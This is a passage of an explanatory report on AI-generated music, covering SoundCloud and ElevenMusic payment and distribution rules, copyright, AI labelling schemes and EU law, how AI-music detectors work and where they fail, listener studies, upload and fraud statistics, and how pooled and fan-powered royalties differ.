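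In Britain, copyright in a sound recording also belongs to whoever arranged for it to be made, even if the recording is not creative.

British law is still uncertain. Music must be original to qualify for copyright, and judges usually look for originality in a human author's creative choices, but a computer-generated work by definition has no human author. The government also consulted in December 2024 on abolishing the special rule. A British user has a better argument for copyright than an American one, but building a business on it would be risky.

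### Will SoundCloud pay for plays?

SoundCloud does not pay for fully AI-generated tracks. Its monetization terms, last updated on October 31, 2025, exclude recordings that are "exclusively (100% GenAI) computer-generated" (SoundCloud, 2025). The song from one prompt is clearly excluded. The missed-train ballad almost certainly is too, even though the user owns the lyrics, because a model generated the whole recording.

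The song with a human vocal is not exclusively computer-generated, so this rule does not exclude it. SoundCloud will still approve it for payment only if its AI material comes from one of SoundCloud's AI integration partners. ElevenLabs was not on the June 2026 list of partners, but that list predates the November deal. Seton has since called ElevenLabs a partner, so SoundCloud may well have added it to the list or be about to.

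SoundCloud may not approve ElevenMusic as a partner. It says in *Distribution Rejections & How to Resolve Them* that its approved partners do not rely solely on generative technology and that each includes meaningful human oversight. ElevenMusic fits that description poorly because it can turn a few words into a finished song. Even if SoundCloud does approve it, the monetization terms' rule against fully generated recordings should still apply, because those terms take precedence over SoundCloud's other policies on payment and distribution.

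The same help page says SoundCloud's terms "explicitly prohibit generative AI". This wording is broader than the monetization terms, but reviewers may apply it. Jack Righteous' *Rejected by SoundCloud* reports that a blogger who submitted songs made with Suno received a notice with the same wording and an instruction not to resubmit. The singer should therefore explain in her submission which parts a person performed.

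### How a track qualifies for payment

Artist and Artist Pro subscribers set up monetization themselves by selecting a track in their SoundCloud dashboard. SoundCloud then reviews the track. According to SoundCloud's *Requirements for Monetization*, it must be at least 30 seconds and less than ten minutes long, and the uploader must fully own the rights to it.

That last condition is awkward for a generated backing because the singer owns her vocal, but the backing may have no owner under US law. SoundCloud does allow for material that the uploader did not create. It accepts licensing agreements as evidence, according to *Verify your Rights for Monetization & Distribution*, and it asks people who used a partner's tool to upload proof of subscription or the tool's terms. The singer could submit ElevenLabs' terms, which show that the company does not claim the backing, but SoundCloud has not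 said whether that would be enough.

### Sending a track on to Spotify and Apple Music

The same monetization terms apply to the distribution service in Artist Pro, so a subscriber cannot use SoundCloud to send a fully AI-generated ElevenMusic song to Spotify, Apple Music or any other service. Direct publishing puts the song only on SoundCloud.

If SoundCloud approves the singer's song, it could also go to other services. She would choose the services and promise that the song complies with each one's rules. A service could still refuse it.

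She should also keep the song out of YouTube's Content ID and the similar systems on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. These systems use audio fingerprints to find other uploads of the same recording. SoundCloud sends them only tracks to which the uploader has exclusive rights, because a shared beat or sample could make them flag another musician's song by mistake. A backing that nobody owns creates the same problem.

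A user whom SoundCloud turns down can download the song and try another distributor. ElevenLabs allows this on its general Creator plan and above, but it is unclear whether ElevenMusic Pro does too, as is the case for other streaming releases. The song would then be subject to the rules of that distributor and of each service, including Tidal's coming ban and YouTube's limits on payment.

### Earning inside ElevenMusic

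Fully AI-generated songs can earn money within ElevenLabs' own services. ElevenLabs' *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?* lists royalties among the benefits of ElevenMusic Pro. The amount depends on eligibility thresholds, the platform's revenue and how much people listen, according to ElevenLabs' *Introducing ElevenMusic*.

In May 2026, AI Musicpreneur's *ElevenMusic* put the thresholds at 11,000 lifetime streams and 50 followers. Most hobbyists would struggle to reach those in three free months. Plays on SoundCloud presumably don't count, since they bring ElevenMusic no revenue. However, a listener who finds a song there might then look for its maker on the ElevenMusic app.

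### The Music Marketplace

ElevenLabs also runs the Music Marketplace, which it opened in March 2026. Users offer generated songs there to people who need music for videos, advertisements or events. A buyer chooses one of three licences:

- Social Media covers a creator's own channels, including podcasts and videos that earn money.
- Paid Marketing adds advertisements and work for clients.
- Offline adds live events, shops and other physical venues.

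Creators initially receive 25% of the purchase price, before any fees and taxes, so a $20 licence would earn them up to $5. ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace Addendum* (2026) lets the company set the price and change how it calculates the creator's share. Sellers also give up any claim to royalties from buyers' later use of the song, so they would earn nothing more even if a buyer's advertisement reached ten million people. Deleting the song stops new sales but leaves existing licences in force.

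Buyers on ElevenLabs' Marketplace may not release a purchased song, or their remix of it, on SoundCloud or any other music streaming service. Sellers keep their rights, so a seller whose plan allows streaming can apparently also publish the same song on SoundCloud. It is unclear whether a song made in ElevenMusic can be sold in the Marketplace. The Decoder's *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own* describes the Marketplace as a place for music made with ElevenCreative.

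The Decoder's headline is partly right. In the United States, someone who sells a song generated from one prompt is selling permission to use something that copyright probably doesn't protect. The buyer still gets a convenient download and clear terms of use, but those terms are a contract that binds only the buyer, not a stranger who copies the song from the buyer's video. ElevenLabs also warns that Marketplace songs may be similar or even identical to what other users generate, so a company that wants a distinctive jingle can't be sure a competitor won't get the same one.

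There is little evidence yet of what sellers earn. ElevenLabs promoted the Marketplace by saying it had already paid creators more than $11 million, but that money went to people who had licensed copies of their voices, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace*. Demand for voices is weak evidence of demand for generated songs, especially when the buyers already subscribe to a service that can generate songs for them.

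## How a listener can know that a track is AI-generated

SoundCloud has no general label for AI music, so a listener has to rely on how a track sounds, what the uploader discloses, a tag from the tool that made it, or an AI detector. For an ElevenMusic song, the tag is the strongest evidence because it comes from the tool itself, but only songs that users publish directly to SoundCloud have it. A detector can check any file, but in published tests detectors missed from almost none to more than 90% of AI tracks, depending on the detector, the generator and any later editing.

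### Listening

In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks and decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were, and one was a human recording. According to Deezer (2025), which commissioned the survey, 97% of respondents failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reported that all three tracks were rock music and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

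The 97% figure is the share of respondents who failed the test, not the share of answers that were wrong. Deezer did not explain what counted as failing, but respondents presumably had to judge all three tracks correctly to pass, so someone who got two right would still have failed. Random guessing would produce a pass one time in eight, or 12.5%. Only 3% passed, which suggests that these clips misled people. The survey is good evidence that generated rock can fool a large audience, but three clips are too few to show how often listeners are fooled in general.

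*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a better controlled test. Each pair of songs contained one that someone had made with the generator Suno and shared on Reddit, and one human recording from a collection that predates such services. Each of the 308 listeners in the final sample heard four pairs, two combined at random and two made up of songs that sounded alike.

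Listeners who named one song in a pair as AI-generated were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time for pairs of similar songs, and 75% of the time when those songs had lyrics. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years and people who already knew about AI music services did better. Listeners who explained their choices often mentioned the vocals.

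These percentages make the task look easier than it was. Listeners could also answer that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they could not tell, and 43% of answers were one of these. Only about a third of all answers correctly identified the AI-generated song. The task is harder on SoundCloud, where people hear one song at a time, without a similar human recording to compare it with.

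How often listeners recognize AI-generated music also depends heavily on the generator. *SONICS* (2024) reported that people who heard 25-second clips identified 82% of songs from one version of Suno but only 23% from one model by its rival Udio. Musical training helps only to a limited extent. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 musically trained people whether short melodies came from a person, a model or both, and most answers about the human melodies were wrong. But the melodies lacked the singing and production that give listeners most of their clues.

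None of these experiments used ElevenMusic, and the Suno songs in the controlled test date from February 2025 or earlier. Newer models are probably harder to recognize.

### Disclosure by the uploader

An uploader usually knows how a track was made and can describe it in more detail than any software. On Spotify, this information appears as AI Credits among a song's other credits, following a standard from DDEX, which sets data formats for the music industry. Spotify announced its plans for these credits in September 2025 and gave AI-generated vocals, instrumentation and post-production as examples of what an artist could declare. A singer could therefore disclose an AI-generated backing without implying that the vocals were AI-generated.

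If a song has no AI Credits, listeners cannot tell whether it was made without AI or its uploader did not disclose the AI use.

The record industry has since proposed a simpler system of two voluntary labels for individual tracks. Eight organizations announced it on July 10, 2026, according to IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026). They include IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, the RIAA, which represents them in the United States, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* describes the labels as a capital "AI" for AI-generated tracks and a lower-case "ai" for AI-assisted ones.

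A track counts as AI-generated if generative AI made "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". ARIA, the Australian record industry's trade body, lists three examples: an AI-generated lead vocal, an AI-generated key instrumental performance, and music made entirely from prompts. A track is AI-assisted if humans substantially created it and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, but used generative AI for some expressive elements.

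| Song | Probable label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The missed-train ballad, with the user's own lyrics | AI-generated | A model sang the lead vocal |
| A human vocal over a fully generated backing | AI-generated | A model performed the key instruments |
| A band's song with generated strings in the bridge | AI-assisted | The band performed the lead vocal and main instruments |
| A band's recording that AI only split into stems | Neither | AI created no expressive element |

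A singer who uses a generated backing track gets the stricter label, even though Tidal's ban on wholly generated music shouldn't apply to her song. She may feel that the label misdescribes her work, and it wouldn't help listeners distinguish her song from one made entirely from a prompt. Spotify's more detailed credits describe her song better, but people can understand the two labels at a glance.

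ARIA (2026) applies the July definitions to its Australian music charts from the chart dated August 31, 2026. It admits recordings that use generative AI only if they are substantially human-made, so the singer's song might not qualify.

SoundCloud's ban on passing off AI work as human is a weaker requirement than making everyone disclose AI use.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that supply AI generators and people who use them. Suppliers such as ElevenLabs must mark generated audio in a machine-readable format so that software can recognize it as artificial, but the law does not require anyone to show that mark to listeners.

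Users must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An imitation of a famous singer could qualify, but the missed-train ballad probably would not if its voice resembles nobody in particular. For evidently artistic works, users only have to disclose the AI content in a way that does not spoil people's enjoyment. Someone using a generator for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no such duty.

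The Act set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the machine-readable mark.

European law therefore leaves many generated songs without a visible label. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) notes that the Act does not require labels for every use of AI, and warns that its requirements may not be enough for consumers to act on their preferences.

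SoundCloud leaves this disclosure to the users who are legally required to make it. It is unclear whether SoundCloud reads the machine-readable marks that suppliers must add. Reading them would let it identify many generated songs without relying on the uploader or a detector.

### What the ElevenMusic tag proves

A tool tag shows that a track reached SoundCloud directly from ElevenMusic, which is good evidence that the uploader used the app. It is weak evidence of how much of the song a model made, because a band that generated only a bridge would get the same tag as someone who generated a whole ballad.

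A listener can conclude almost nothing from a missing tag. An untagged song might be an ElevenMusic track that someone uploaded by hand, a track from a generator with no connection to SoundCloud, or a song by a human band. Listeners who learn to look for tags could even trust untagged songs too much.

It is unclear whether users can remove the tag. SoundCloud said in *Demonstrates Commitment to Ethical Use of AI Tools*, its 2024 announcement about an earlier group of partners, that artists could edit newly uploaded tracks, but it did not specify whether they could edit the automatic tag. If they can, the tag is another form of voluntary disclosure. SoundCloud could settle this by locking the tag and letting users add an explanation beside it, which would help a band that generated only the bridge of a song.

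It is also uncertain whether the tag follows a song to other services. This matters mainly for AI-assisted tracks, because SoundCloud does not distribute fully AI-generated ones. SoundCloud asks for details such as the title, the main artist and the composer's legal name for distribution, but it has not said whether it passes on the tool tag. Spotify or Apple Music could show the information only if SoundCloud sent it in a form they accept, or if the artist declared it again.

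Kobalt promised its songwriters watermarks, which are signals hidden in the audio. A watermark like this could survive downloading and distribution, but SoundCloud would need software to read it, and the signal would have to survive compression and editing.

### How a detector finds traces of a generator

Detectors can identify generated music without help from the uploader because many generators leave a regular pattern in the sound. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) explains the pattern and how to find it. Two of the researchers work at Deezer Research.

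Most music generators create a compressed representation of a song and then expand it into a full audio signal. The expansion usually takes several steps, called transposed convolutions, which each increase the number of audio samples per second. These steps also add faint peaks of energy at evenly spaced frequencies. A step that multiplies the number of samples by *k*, starting from *f* samples per second, produces ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks spaced *f* hertz apart, where ⌊*k*/2⌋ is *k*/2 rounded down.

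Suppose a step turns 8,000 samples per second into 32,000. Then *k* is 4, and there are three peaks, at 0, 8,000 and 16,000 hertz. A real generator combines several such steps, so its pattern is more complicated. The pattern depends on the generator's design, not the songs used to train it. When Deezer's researchers trained the same design on different music collections, the peaks stayed in the same places.

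A detector that Deezer's researchers published in 2025 uses this pattern as a fingerprint:

1. It measures how much energy the track has at each frequency, moment by moment.
2. It averages those measurements over time. Notes and words change throughout a song, but the generator's peaks stay at the same frequencies and so stand out.
3. It subtracts a smooth baseline, which removes most of the music's own energy and leaves the narrow peaks.
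4. It keeps only the frequencies between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz, where the peaks are most useful.
5. It compares the result with what it learned from known human and AI-generated tracks, and calculates a score.

This method was more than 99% accurate in its developers' own tests. It needs little computing power, and its results are fairly easy to explain because a reviewer can see which peaks led to a flag. Other detectors use neural networks that learn from many features of a recording at once, which makes their decisions harder to check.

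### Edited audio

Changing a track's speed is enough to defeat the 2025 method. Playing a generated song 25% faster moves a peak at 8,000 hertz to 10,000, so the detector finds peaks in the wrong places. Dugelay and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of AI tracks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On songs from Suno's version 5, the score fell from 0.998 to 0.008 when the detector had trained only on unedited tracks.

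The new detector puts the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Changing a track's speed multiplies every frequency by the same number, which shifts the whole pattern along this scale without changing its shape. The detector slides a reference pattern along the scale until it finds the best match, which also shows how much someone changed the speed. After training on speed-altered tracks, it scored 0.986 on altered Suno songs. But it scored only 0.279 when the researchers changed the pitch without changing the length, and they did not test equalization or file compression.

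*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of detectors, tested 11 of them on a collection of 361,166 tracks. The table shows results for Deezer's published method, a neural network named ResNet18, and Ircam Amplify's commercial detector, which Tidal uses.

| Test | Deezer's published method | ResNet18 | Ircam Amplify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tracks missed after MP3 compression | 12.3% | 0.9% | 63.6% |
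| AI tracks missed after loudness adjustment | 5.2% | 2.0% | 41.9% |
| AI tracks missed after a change of pitch or timing | 93.6% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Human tracks remixed by AI that it missed | 36.8% | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| Unfamiliar human tracks wrongly flagged | 5.6% | Over 40% | Not tested |

ResNet18 wrongly flagged more than 40% of the human recordings in the last row, which came from a different collection than its training music and were all uploaded before 2010. It otherwise looks like the best choice, and it was nearly perfect on the kinds of music it had trained on. But for a service like SoundCloud, with hundreds of millions of old and unusual recordings, wrongly flagging human music would be a much worse fault than missing some generated songs.

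Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of unedited AI tracks, and Liu and colleagues' figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of human ones. It probably works better for Tidal than these results suggest, because most of the 4,500 AI tracks in the test came from research models that few uploaders use, and only 500 came from Suno and Udio. Tidal can also set its own threshold for flagging a track.

### New generators and mixed tracks

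A detector that relies on a fingerprint must learn the fingerprint of each new generator. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) tested a public research version of Deezer's detector, which differs from the one Deezer uses on its service. The research version caught 97% of Suno tracks and 88% of Udio tracks, but only 33% of tracks from a set covering nine other generators.

Its false alarm rate also varied with the source of the human music. It wrongly flagged 2% of recordings from the Free Music Archive, a research collection, but 21% of a small set of web recordings that Oh had chosen to be difficult. Musicians can therefore learn little about their own risk from a single advertised error rate.

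Liu and colleagues used ten generators, none from ElevenLabs, and Dugelay and colleagues used only Suno and Udio, so neither paper shows how well detectors recognize ElevenMusic songs. Deezer says it can extend its detector to almost any generator if it has suitable examples. ElevenLabs could make that easier by giving streaming services a large set of songs whenever it releases a new model.

*Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) reports that traces of a generated stem remain after someone mixes it with human recordings, but that an ordinary yes-or-no detector cannot distinguish the mix from a fully generated track. Such a detector might flag both the singer's track with the generated backing and the missed-train ballad. A service using one would still need information from the uploader to decide which of the record industry's two labels a song should carry.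 This supports Seton's explanation of why SoundCloud has no general label.

### How often a flag is wrong

Even a very accurate detector can wrongly flag many human-made tracks if few of the tracks it checks are AI-generated. Suppose it checks 10,000 uploads, catches 99% of the AI tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones.

| AI share of uploads | AI tracks caught | AI tracks missed | Human tracks wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
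|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 44% | 4,356 | 44 | 56 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 495 | 5 | 95 | 16.1% |

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 tracks, and it flags 99% of the AI-generated ones and 1% of the human-made ones. If 44% of the tracks are AI-generated, it wrongly flags 56 of the 5,600 human-made tracks, which is about 1.3% of its 4,412 flags. If only 5% are AI-generated, it wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human-made tracks, which is about 16% of its 590 flags.

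The higher shares are realistic for new uploads. Tidal reported 43% in November, and *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) cites a July announcement by Deezer that AI music had passed 50% of its new uploads. The 5% case is closer to a scan of a whole catalogue, since Tidal had tagged 6.3% of its catalogue as AI. A service should therefore trust a flag on a ten-year-old recording less than one on a new upload.

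In every row, a human musician's track has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, but how much a moderator should trust a flag varies from row to row.

With a weaker detector, more than half of the flags would be wrong. Oh found a detection rate of only 33% for AI tracks in the nine-generator set, and a false-flag rate of 2% for human tracks in the Free Music Archive. At those rates, if 5% of 10,000 tracks were AI-generated, the detector would flag 165 AI tracks and 190 human ones.

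Dugelay and colleagues warn that a wrong flag can irreparably harm a musician's income and reputation. They recommend using detection scores as one piece of evidence for a human reviewer, not as the sole basis for automatic penalties. A reviewer could ask the musician for project files or separate stems and listen to their earlier releases. This takes time, but a service can limit such reviews to tracks whose uploaders appeal or stand to lose money.

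### What listeners say they want

In the Deezer and Ipsos survey, 80% of respondents agreed that fully AI-generated music should carry a clear label. Among streaming service users, 73% wanted to know when a service recommends such music, 45% wanted to filter it out, and 40% said they would skip it without listening. But 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

Deezer has moved to sell its detection technology, so it had an interest in these answers. Nearly all respondents had also failed a test before answering, which may have made labels seem more necessary. Still, it would take a considerable bias to turn a minority into an 80% majority.

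Interest in AI music also appears to be falling. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) described research by the entertainment data company Luminate, which found that net interest in the use of AI to create music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. A negative figure means that more people are uninterested than interested.

These surveys record what people say about AI music in general. Someone who tells Ipsos they would skip every generated song might still let one play while washing the dishes, even after noticing the label.

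### How a label changes ratings

Researchers can separate the effect of a label from the quality of the music by playing the same recording under different descriptions. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, did this with 178 people and 76 AI-generated clips. They told one group that the music was by AI and another that it came from film soundtracks. A third group had to guess whether a human or an AI had composed each clip.

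On a five-point scale, people rated the clips 2.88 on average when they thought AI had made them and 3.18 when they thought they were soundtracks. The group that had to guess averaged 2.87, almost the same as the AI group, so the word "soundtrack" may have raised ratings more than the AI label lowered them. The difference between the AI and soundtrack groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for listeners' personalities and attitudes to AI. People who disliked AI generally gave lower ratings in every group.

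Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, found a clearer effect in an experiment with 1,248 German-speaking listeners. Those who did not know the songs' origin slightly preferred the AI-generated ones. Disclosing that a song was AI-generated reduced listeners' wish to hear it again and the amount they would pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. Disclosure had not lowered ratings in the researchers' earlier experiment, which tested electronic dance music with 425 people.

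Genre may explain part of the difference. The review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes research in which an AI label lowered ratings of classical music but did not consistently lower those of electronic music, perhaps because listeners already expect electronic music to sound artificial. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes 64 students in Singapore who felt more positive emotions when they believed that AI had made a pop song. That sample is small and young, so it is weaker evidence than the German experiment, but it makes a universal dislike of AI labels unlikely.

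In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), one group heard the music without labels. Of those in the group who preferred an AI-generated piece of calm music, 94% thought that a human had composed it. Someone who enjoys an untagged song on SoundCloud may likewise assume that a person made it.

All these experiments measured ratings, feelings or stated intentions. Willingness to pay comes closest to real behaviour, but participants still reported it in a study, not while choosing what to play at home. SoundCloud could learn more by comparing how often listeners skip, save and replay similar songs with and without a visible tag.

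A false label can also affect how people hear human music. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, played short instrumental pieces to 300 people and labeled each one as composed by a human or by AI, sometimes incorrectly. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labeled human and 50% of those labeled AI, regardless of who or what had composed them. If a detector wrongly flags a musician's song, listeners could therefore engage with it less, even if the service keeps it online and pays for every play.

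## What AI tracks do to listening and musicians' pay

On Deezer in June 2026, fully AI-generated tracks made up about half of new uploads but only 1–3% of plays, and bots probably produced most of those plays. Critics of AI music often cite uploads, while its defenders cite plays. Musicians' pay depends more on plays than on uploads. It also depends on how a service divides its revenue, which SoundCloud does differently from Spotify.

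### How many AI tracks arrive

Deezer runs its own AI detector on the music that record companies and distributors deliver. Young (2025), in *50,000 AI-Generated Tracks Flood Deezer Daily; Listeners Can’t Tell the Difference*, reported that the number of AI tracks rose from 10,000 a day in January 2025 to 30,000 in September and 50,000 in November. The later figures come from CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026) for January, Leong's *AI‑Generated Music Surges to 44% of New Uploads on Deezer* for April, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) for June. The fourth column shows the total minus the AI tracks.

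| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day | AI share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | 3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | About 90,000 | 1–3% |

The number of other tracks has barely changed, so AI music has mostly added to what people were already releasing, although the fourth column also includes any AI tracks that the detector missed. Growth in AI uploads may have slowed. In November 2026 Deezer was still receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of its uploads, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*.

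Tidal put the AI share at 43% of deliveries over the 90 days before November 24. IBTimes UK's *Tidal To Block up to 85,000 Songs Daily* (2026) reports that the share passed 60% on November 6, but one large delivery can distort a single day's share, so the 90-day figure is the better guide. Tidal and Deezer use different detectors, so their broadly similar shares are some evidence that AI tracks do make up a large part of deliveries, even if each detector makes errors.

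Adding the two services' counts together would probably count many tracks twice, because distributors usually send the same track to many services at once. Neither count covers SoundCloud.

### How many people play them

Deezer attributes the small share of plays partly to its policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations. A service that recommended them would probably see a larger share, so 1–3% isn't a safe estimate for Spotify or SoundCloud.

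Many of the plays are also fake. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. Its earlier estimate for AI-generated tracks, from November 2025, was up to 70%. Deezer identifies fraud with its own systems and does not describe the method in its announcement. "Up to" suggests a maximum, so the average may be lower.

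Of every 1,000 plays on Deezer, 10 to 30 are of AI tracks. If the 2025 fraud rates still apply, only about 1.5 to 4.5 of those come from people actually listening. Eighty of the 1,000 plays would be fraudulent, but only about 9 to 26 of them would be of AI tracks. More than two thirds of the fraud would therefore involve tracks that Deezer does not classify as fully AI-generated. Plays of AI tracks are much more likely to be fake than other plays, but a service that deleted every AI track would still have most of its fraud. This supports SoundCloud's decision to apply its rules against bots to everyone.

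Genuine listening to AI tracks is small but widespread. Deezer examined the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one fully AI-generated track in 57% of them. In its survey of streaming users, a different group of people, 74% thought they had none. A single track was enough for a library to count towards the 57%. If a typical library holds 500 songs and AI tracks are scattered at random, 57% of libraries would contain one even if only about one song in 600 were AI-generated. The finding is better evidence that people fail to notice these tracks than that they listen to them often.

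Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people replay AI songs they like just as they would other songs, but become much less attached to the artists behind them. He also said that AI music should earn money if users want to hear it. Under pooled royalties, a play from an indifferent listener earns as much as one from a fan, so having fewer devoted fans would affect income from concerts and merchandise more than royalties.

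### The North Carolina streaming fraud

The best-documented case of AI tracks taking money from musicians is that of Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina. On October 6, 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) describes the case as the first federal prosecution for music streaming fraud.

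Smith ran the scheme from 2017 to 2024. He opened thousands of streaming accounts under false names, enlisting people in the United States and abroad to help register them. He paid for the subscriptions with debit cards he got under false pretences from a company that supplies businesses with cards for their employees. Software then played his songs on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat* puts the number of bot accounts at up to 10,000 at a time.

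In the indictment *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), US Department of Justice prosecutors alleged that Smith bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator, whom they described as the head of an AI music company. They said he sometimes received thousands of songs a week.

Smith needed so many songs because services look for sudden jumps in the plays of a single song. As he explained in an October 2018 email quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams." The bots would have collected royalties on any song he owned, but AI let him cheaply make enough songs to hide them.

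In April 2023, the bots played Smith's songs 80.9 million times through YouTube Music family plans, while Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million plays through the same plans. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (2026) opens by saying that Smith's songs had nearly nine times as many plays as Swift's, but the comparison leaves out listeners on individual plans, free accounts and other services. The bots' total is still remarkable, equal to about 270 songs a day per account if all 10,000 accounts had been on YouTube Music.

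When prosecutors charged Smith, they said he had collected over $10 million (Neumeister, Associated Press, 2024). He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and the judge ordered him to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

Smith's lawyers asked for probation, arguing that the loss to each artist was negligible, while prosecutors wanted at least 46 months in prison. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, wrote to the judge that every fraudulent play had diluted the value of every legitimate one in the same accounting period. Both descriptions of the harm can be accurate. Spread evenly over a million musicians, $8.1 million is about $8 each over seven years, which few would notice. But Smith was one man, and if the 8% of plays that Deezer considers fraudulent went undetected on a pooled service, honest musicians would lose about 8% of their royalties.

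Smaller-scale fraud does not require AI. In March 2024, a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months for using bots to inflate plays of 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide.

### What one bot can take

Smith's method worked because the services he targeted use pooled royalties. Michigan Public names Spotify and Apple Music among the companies that pay this way. An invented example shows how pooling rewards bots and how fan-powered royalties differ.

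Suppose a service has 100 listeners and one bot account. Each of the 101 accounts contributes $7 to royalties after the service takes its share, for a total of $707. Each listener plays 100 tracks in a month, which adds up to 10,000 plays. The bot adds another 10,000 plays, all of tracks its owner uploaded. That is about 330 a day, close to the rate in Smith's case.

Under pooled royalties, the service divides $707 by 20,000 plays and pays about 3.5 cents for each. The bot's tracks have half the plays, so they receive half the money. Under fan-powered royalties, the service divides each account's $7 only among the artists that account played, so the bot can direct no more than its own $7.

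| | Pooled royalties | Fan-powered royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Bot's tracks | $353.50 | $7.00 |
| All other tracks | $353.50 | $700.00 |
| Average for a genuine play | 3.5 cents | 7 cents |

The fraudster turns $7 into $353.50 with pooling, but with fan-powered royalties he gets back only the $7, which is less than he paid for the subscription because the service kept its share. SoundCloud's *Fan-powered Royalties* also argues that bots have little influence when there is no pool.

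The protection is incomplete. SoundCloud also pays according to the advertisements a listener hears, so a fraudster could earn something by running a bot on a free account. Advertisers would then lose money by paying to play ads to a bot. A fraudster could also break into a real subscriber's account and redirect that person's $7.

The choice of method also matters when honest listeners play a lot of background music. Suppose there is no bot, but one of the 100 listeners leaves an AI-generated sleep playlist running and plays 1,000 tracks. The playlist's tracks would earn $64.22 of the $700 under pooled royalties, more than nine times what the listener contributed, compared with $7 under fan-powered royalties. This kind of listening worries Warner's Robert Kyncl, and no fraud detector would stop it, since a real person chose the music.

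However, fan-powered royalties do not protect musicians from ordinary competition with AI-generated songs. If every listener plays 100 songs, and one listener plays 80 by human musicians and 20 AI-generated ones, the AI-generated songs earn a fifth of that listener's $7 under either method.

### Which SoundCloud money goes to the artists a fan plays

On April 1, 2021, SoundCloud replaced pooling with fan-powered royalties for independent artists who monetize their music directly with the company. SoundCloud tells musicians that a fan's subscription or advertising money goes to the artists that fan played.

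Warner later became the first major label to adopt the method (Richards, 2022), and SoundCloud extended it to Merlin's members in May 2023 (SoundCloud, 2023). It is unclear whether Universal and Sony have joined. According to Hypebot, musicians who sent their tracks to SoundCloud through an outside distributor such as DistroKid could not take part at the 2021 launch. Some of SoundCloud's royalties may therefore still come from a pool.

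Other services use their own payment methods. When an Artist Pro subscriber uses SoundCloud to distribute a song to Spotify, for example, Spotify calculates the payment and SoundCloud passes it on.

SoundCloud's guide for artists gives a range of $0.0025 to $0.004 a play, with no minimum number of plays, so 1,000 plays of an AI-assisted song that qualifies for payment would bring in $2.50 to $4. The research company MIDiA studied 118,000 independent artists on SoundCloud and found that 56% earned more than they would have from a shared pool, according to Mixmag Asia. The other 44% did not, as expected, because SoundCloud's payment method only redistributes the same money.

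Fully AI-generated tracks earn nothing on SoundCloud under its current rules, but they could still reduce other musicians' pay. SoundCloud bases an artist's pay from each fan on the time that fan spends listening to the artist "compared to their total monthly listening". Suppose a subscriber contributes $7 and splits their listening equally between unpaid ElevenMusic songs and a human band. The band receives $3.50 if total listening includes the unpaid songs, or $7 if SoundCloud counts only monetized tracks. SoundCloud doesn't specify on its help page which method it uses, though it does say that the money goes only to artists the fan played. For musicians who compete with free uploads of any kind, this matters more than the fraud rules.

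### What popular AI acts earn

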